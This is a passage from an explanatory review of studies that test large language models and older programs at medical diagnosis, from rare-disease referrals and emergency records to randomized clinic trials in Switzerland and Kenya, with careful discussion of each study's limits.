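Unlike the conference cases, the cases in the next test by Buckley's group did not all end with an answer. They came from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research program for people whose illness remains unexplained after extensive investigation. CaBot, now using the newer model GPT-5.4, received health care providers' referral letters for 72 patients. The network's evaluation later found a diagnosis for 26 of them. For the other 46, the experts had only a suspected diagnosis based on the records.

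| CaBot's result | All 72 patients | 26 with a diagnosis from the evaluation | 46 with a suspected diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right general category | 50 (69%) | 16 (62%) | 34 (74%) |
| Specific disease or gene named | 46 (64%) | 13 (50%) | 33 (72%) |

According to the abstract, CaBot identified the "working diagnosis" in 69% of cases, but the results section shows that this figure counts every case in which it got the general category right. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 64% of cases. Its first choice was right in 49% of cases, or 46% if only exact diagnoses count. For the 46 suspected diagnoses, the figures measure agreement with the network's experts, who may turn out to be wrong.

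A more serious problem is that many of the letters seem to have mentioned the correct diagnosis. In 26 cases where the letter did not, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 8 (31%) and put the correct diagnosis first in 6 (23%). It named the disease or gene in 38 of the other 46 cases (83%), though some of those letters may not have mentioned it either. Picking the right possibility out of a long letter is useful, because the referring doctors could not settle on it, but it is a different skill from thinking of a disease that nobody had raised.

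The lower figure of 31% is still respectable, because these patients had already seen many doctors and the usual physician baseline would be close to zero by design. Even 31% of such patients would be a lot of people, though with only 26 cases the true rate could be from about 14% to 52%. A doctor would also have to know which of CaBot's suggestions to pursue, which the study did not test.

### Grading the reasoning

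A model can name the right disease for poor reasons, so it is useful to grade its reasoning too. Brodeur's group did this with o1-preview on 20 cases from NEJM Healer, a teaching platform that reveals each case in stages, from the patient's arrival to the test results. Physicians graded the written reasoning at each of four stages on a ten-point scale called R-IDEA, which gives credit for a clear summary of the patient, a ranked list of diseases, and reasons for and against them. Nori and colleagues note that the Healer cases are for trainees and are easier than the conferences.

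o1-preview earned a perfect score on 78 of the 80 write-ups and GPT-4 on 47. Attending physicians did so about a third of the time and residents about a fifth. As with the rubric in Goh's trial, some of the lead probably comes from thoroughness. A busy doctor may see no reason to write down why a healthy young patient isn't having a heart attack, and loses the points for it.

The same cases also came with a list of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, diseases so dangerous that a doctor should consider them as soon as the patient arrives. At that stage, considering them matters more than writing up the reasoning well. On this measure o1-preview lost most of its advantage and did not include significantly more of these diagnoses than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. Twenty cases are too few to rule out a modest improvement, but the result shows that a near-perfect score for written reasoning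 does not necessarily bring a comparable gain in safety.

Bokov and colleagues extended this kind of grading to whole second opinions in October 2026. They used 300 solved NEJM cases, 110 to compare an LLM judge's ratings with physicians' and 190 for the test itself. Each of eight models wrote opinions in the roles of different specialists, then simulated a conference to combine them into one report. The judge graded the 3,040 final reports on qualities including factual accuracy, treatment plan, and safety.

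OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol came first on every component and needed the fewest rounds to reach agreement. The choice of model mattered more than whether the report followed a set structure, though structure helped seven of the eight models, most clearly with the treatment plan. The combined reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five qualities graded in both. Physicians graded the work but wrote no competing opinions, so the study compares the models only with one another. Bokov's group warns against treating agreement as a sign of quality, because discussion among models can lead them to drop a correct minority view.

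## From published cases to hospital patients, 2024 to 2026

A hospital record is much less tidy than a conference case. Several people write it, often in a hurry, and many of its test results have nothing to do with the reason the patient came in. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested LLMs on the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain, the complaint de Dombal had chosen at Leeds. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel).

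For 80 of these patients, the models and four hospital doctors received all the information they needed at once. Three German residents averaged 87.5% correct and a more senior American doctor got 92.5%, while the models averaged 16 to 25 points below the doctors. Three of the models were then tested on all the patients and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans themselves. Their accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points, to between 46% and 55%.

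Some of the failures were basic. Hager's team gave the models laboratory results with their normal ranges and asked whether each result was low, normal or high. The best of the three models recognized 77% of the high results and 70% of the low ones, and Llama 2 Chat recognized only 27% of the low ones. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Asking for the "primary diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by almost 9 percentage points.

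All five models in the study were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The database's rules prohibited sending records to outside companies, so Hager's team could not test GPT-4. The conclusion in their abstract, about "current state-of-the-art LLMs", was therefore too broad even in 2024.

Stronger models have since reversed the result on records from the same database. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarizes a study by Ferber and colleagues that used GPT-4o and o1-preview on emergency cases with eight possible diagnoses. On 311 cases, the AI system was right 87.8% of the time and ten physicians 78.1%. The system also requested more of the relevant procedures (53.5% against 38.3%). But the patients' side of the conversation came from discharge summaries, which doctors usually write after they know the diagnosis, so the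 simulated patients may have mentioned the telling symptoms more readily than real ones would.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues used records from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They chose 76 patients at random from those whom the hospital went on to admit, and divided each record at three points:

1. At triage, the record held little more than the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, with a nurse's note.
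2. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, it also held the doctors' notes and the results of any tests and scans done so far.
3. At admission to a ward or intensive care, it included the inpatient team's own examination and assessment.

At each point, o1 (the full version of o1-preview), GPT-4o and two experienced internists each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other internists graded the lists on the Bond scale without knowing who or what had written them. According to *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026), the researchers used the records without cleaning them up. The table counts the patients for whom a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it (a Bond score of 4 or 5).

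| | Triage | After the emergency doctor | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51 (67.1%) | 55 (72.4%) | 62 (81.6%) |
| First internist | 42 (55.3%) | 47 (61.8%) | 60 (78.9%) |
| Second internist | 38 (50.0%) | 40 (52.6%) | 53 (69.7%) |

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes one of the patients, who had a blood clot in the lungs and got worse after improving at first. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model found a history of lupus in the patient's record and correctly suggested that lupus, which can inflame the heart, was the cause.

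o1's lead was statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission. With only two internists, it is hard to say where a typical one would fall. At admission they differed from each other by seven patients, while o1 was only two patients ahead of the better one.

The grading was also somewhat inconsistent, since the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. Brodeur's group reports that the blinding worked, and it clearly did for most lists. One grader guessed the source of about one list in six, and the published percentages imply that more than 90% of those guesses were correct. The other guessed much less often and was right only about half the time. Knowing the source could therefore have influenced only a small share of the grades.

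The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, included three more patients than the journal version and reported nearly the same percentages. The journal version dropped the word "superhuman".

### Why the lead shrank

All three improved as the record grew, the internists more than o1. Between triage and admission, o1's total rose by 11 patients, the first internist's by 18 and the second's by 15. But o1's lead over the second internist rose from 13 patients to 15 before falling to 9.

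The contents of the record probably explain much of this. By admission, the record includes the admitting team's assessment and, for many patients, the decisive blood test or scan. A reader who finds "likely pulmonary embolism" in the admission note doesn't have to come up with that diagnosis. At triage, the reader has only a few facts that fit dozens of diseases, so it helps to remember many diseases and how they usually begin. o1 also diagnosed two-thirds of the patients correctly at triage, which left it less room to improve.

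Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, suggests another explanation in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things). Internists seldom work at triage, where emergency physicians get far more practice at making lists from very little information. But internists regularly take over patients at admission, which on her account is why they caught up at that stage.

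The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. If her explanation is right, emergency physicians would perform as well as o1 at the start, or nearly as well. If the contents of the record matter instead, they would also start behind o1 and then catch up.

### What emergency doctors do at triage

Several headlines said that AI had beaten emergency doctors, but the Boston study compared o1 with internists. NPR and TechCrunch changed their headlines after the criticism. *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a retrospective study from Zhejiang University's hospital in China, tested 15 junior emergency doctors on 154 emergency patients. They got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and 86.0% for ChatGPT-4o. This makes it less likely that o1 led in Boston only because it was compared with internists,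 but experienced emergency doctors might still do better.

Panthagani mainly objects to the task. An emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. If the doctor can name only five causes of chest pain, the list will favor heart attack and other dangerous conditions over heartburn, even when heartburn is more likely. Under the Bond score, leaving out heartburn is a failure if the patient turns out to have it. She would rather know how often a model misses a deadly disease.

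Brodeur and colleagues largely agree. They write that emergency department decisions often concern urgency, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and they call their experiment a "proof of concept". The only measure of dangerous misses in their paper comes from the NEJM Healer teaching cases, where o1-preview had no significant advantage. Everyone in the emergency department experiment was ill enough for the hospital to admit, so the results can't show whether o1 would raise false alarms about people who could safely go home.

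Another limitation is that o1 and the internists worked only from text. That made the comparison even, but a doctor at the bedside can also see and hear the patient, so the internists' 50% and 55% at triage may understate what doctors can do in person. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Narang for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026) that he looks at patients and hears "the hesitation in their voices". He thinks LLMs are good at combining information a physician has already gathered, or at gathering it by talking with a patient, but poor at the rest of the diagnostic work. Panthagani similarly objects that the records reflected the work of the emergency team, which had examined the patients and chosen the tests. This objection applies least at triage, where the team had done the least and o1's lead over the better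 internist was largest.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that nobody had analyzed which patients o1 got wrong. Its errors might be concentrated among the elderly, people who don't speak English or patients with unusual symptoms, and an average would hide that. Peter Brodeur himself says that o1 tends to suggest unnecessary tests. Rodman doubts o1 would have done as well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in the hospital.

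Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients* points out that the experiment had no effect on anyone's care. Rodman says the results show that the models' diagnostic performance on written cases holds up on real clinical data, but that this doesn't mean deploying a model would improve patient care. Testing that requires a study in which doctors or patients use the program before anyone knows the diagnosis.

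### Isabel in four Swiss emergency departments

A randomized trial had already tested an older program in this way. In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) chose Isabel because it had the highest accuracy in the 2016 meta-analysis. Two earlier randomized trials of general-purpose programs had measured diagnostic quality only as a secondary question, and neither found a benefit.

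From June 2022 to June 2023, four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel. The patients had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague complaints such as weakness. In the Isabel periods, a resident questioned and examined the patient, typed the relevant findings into the program and received a list of suggested diagnoses. The program had failed in earlier years for lack of use, but this time study nurses reminded residents who forgot, so it did not fail for that reason.

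The main measure was whether any possible sign of a poor diagnosis appeared within 14 days: the diagnosis changed, the patient needed unplanned care or died, or a ward had to send the patient to intensive care within a day of arrival.

| | Patients | With at least one such event |
|---|---|---|
| With Isabel | 559 | 100 (18%) |
| Without Isabel | 645 | 119 (18%) |

Patients did not do significantly better with Isabel. After adjustment, the odds of an event were 4% lower, with a confidence interval from 29% lower to 30% higher.

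The trial could still have missed a modest benefit. Two emergency specialists reviewed the records of 100 patients and found a missed opportunity to diagnose in 54% of those with an event and 4% of those without one. Nearly half of the events therefore involved no diagnostic mistake that a better list could have prevented. Since 18% of patients in the trial had an event, about 10% of all patients had an event that involved a missed opportunity. The trial was designed to detect a drop of 5 percentage points, so Isabel would have had to prevent about half of these mistakes for the effect to show. An experienced doctor also discussed every case with the resident before the patient left the emergency department, and may have caught some of the mistakes that Isabel would have.

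### AMIE before the doctor's appointment

Google's AMIE had done well in studies with actors playing patients. In one, also summarized in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, its first diagnosis was right in 78% of 159 scenarios, compared with 66% for primary care physicians. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with real patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic. In this study, 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version of AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models with no extra medical training, unlike the version tested on the NEJM cases.

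AMIE asked about the patient's symptoms, summarized the answers and let the patient correct the summary, then named possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinic's doctor or nurse practitioner received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every conversation by screen sharing, ready to stop it if the patient seemed in danger or distress.

No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations, a result compatible with a true rate of stopped conversations of up to about 3%. Supervisors spoke up three times, once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as still to come.

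Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read each chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included that one, or something very close, for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who completed both parts of the study. It was in the top three for 73 patients (75%) and first for 55 (56%).

For 52 of the 98 patients behind these figures, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE was scored against a clinician's judgment. In many cases that clinician had already received AMIE's list. If AMIE suggested a strained muscle and the clinician agreed, AMIE would be counted as right. Its accuracy did tend to be higher for the 52 patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, but the 52 also tended to have minor complaints that went away by themselves, which may be easier to diagnose.

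The same overlap affects the comparison with the clinic's staff, because the clinicians also had access to AI. They had all been sent AMIE's transcript, though in 16 of 60 completed surveys they reported having had no chance to read it. Physicians who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's and the clinicians' lists of diagnoses as similar in quality, and their ratings of whether the treatment plans were safe and appropriate did not differ significantly. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE had to write its plan before anyone had examined the patient, which put it at a disadvantage.

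Patients were satisfied with the conversations and thought better of AI afterward. The study had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether the conversations helped them recover sooner or avoid a wrong diagnosis. The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study, but participants had to have English as their primary language and a computer to type on, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

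### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The largest randomized test so far of how an LLM affects patients' outcomes took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and works without a doctor in the room. Penda's program, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o in the background. A green signal means GPT-4o found no problem, yellow a minor one and red a critical one. The officer doesn't have to ask for advice or enter the case twice, which is roughly what Britto had wanted for Isabel.

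In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but the AI tool displayed a yellow box with an instruction to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

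In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed an earlier version of the program using 1,469 records from 2024. It made a harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the officer's final notes. In 118 records (8.0%), its advice led the officer to remove a risk that had been in the original notes.

Penda then redesigned the program and tested it with OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits and reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program. Physicians judged these errors from the written record, so the reductions don't establish that patients got better faster.

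The randomized trial that followed measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had used the program.

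| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalized or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Patients with AI Consult had slightly more treatment failures, yet Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease, a figure from the analysis adjusted for clinic and clinical officer. Adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of those without it. If failures are more common at a clinic like that, the AI Consult group can have more of them overall even if the program slightly reduces failures at every clinic.

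After adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore neither showed that patients fared better nor ruled out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a program that only comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

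The notes did improve with AI Consult. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the physicians on the panel had 74% higher odds of considering the recorded diagnosis appropriate and 71% higher odds of considering the treatment plan appropriate. Some of this improvement may be GPT-4o's own writing, since officers could copy its suggestions into the record. A better diagnosis in the notes also can't help much if the patient would have recovered anyway, as most people with colds and fevers do.

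Officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. Officers followed it completely in 20% and partly in 57%. The panel thought their decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of the cases. Physicians in the vignette trials had also passed over correct suggestions, but that only lowered their scores on a rubric.

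Agweyu's team still considers it unclear what a trial of such a general program should measure. De Dombal's study at Leeds, which was not randomized, could count burst appendixes. That outcome depends directly on a prompt diagnosis and was common enough to show a change in a few hundred patients. A program that comments on conditions from malaria to high blood pressure has no single outcome like that. Counting only deaths and hospitalizations leaves too few events, and counting every unresolved symptom includes many that no diagnosis would have changed.
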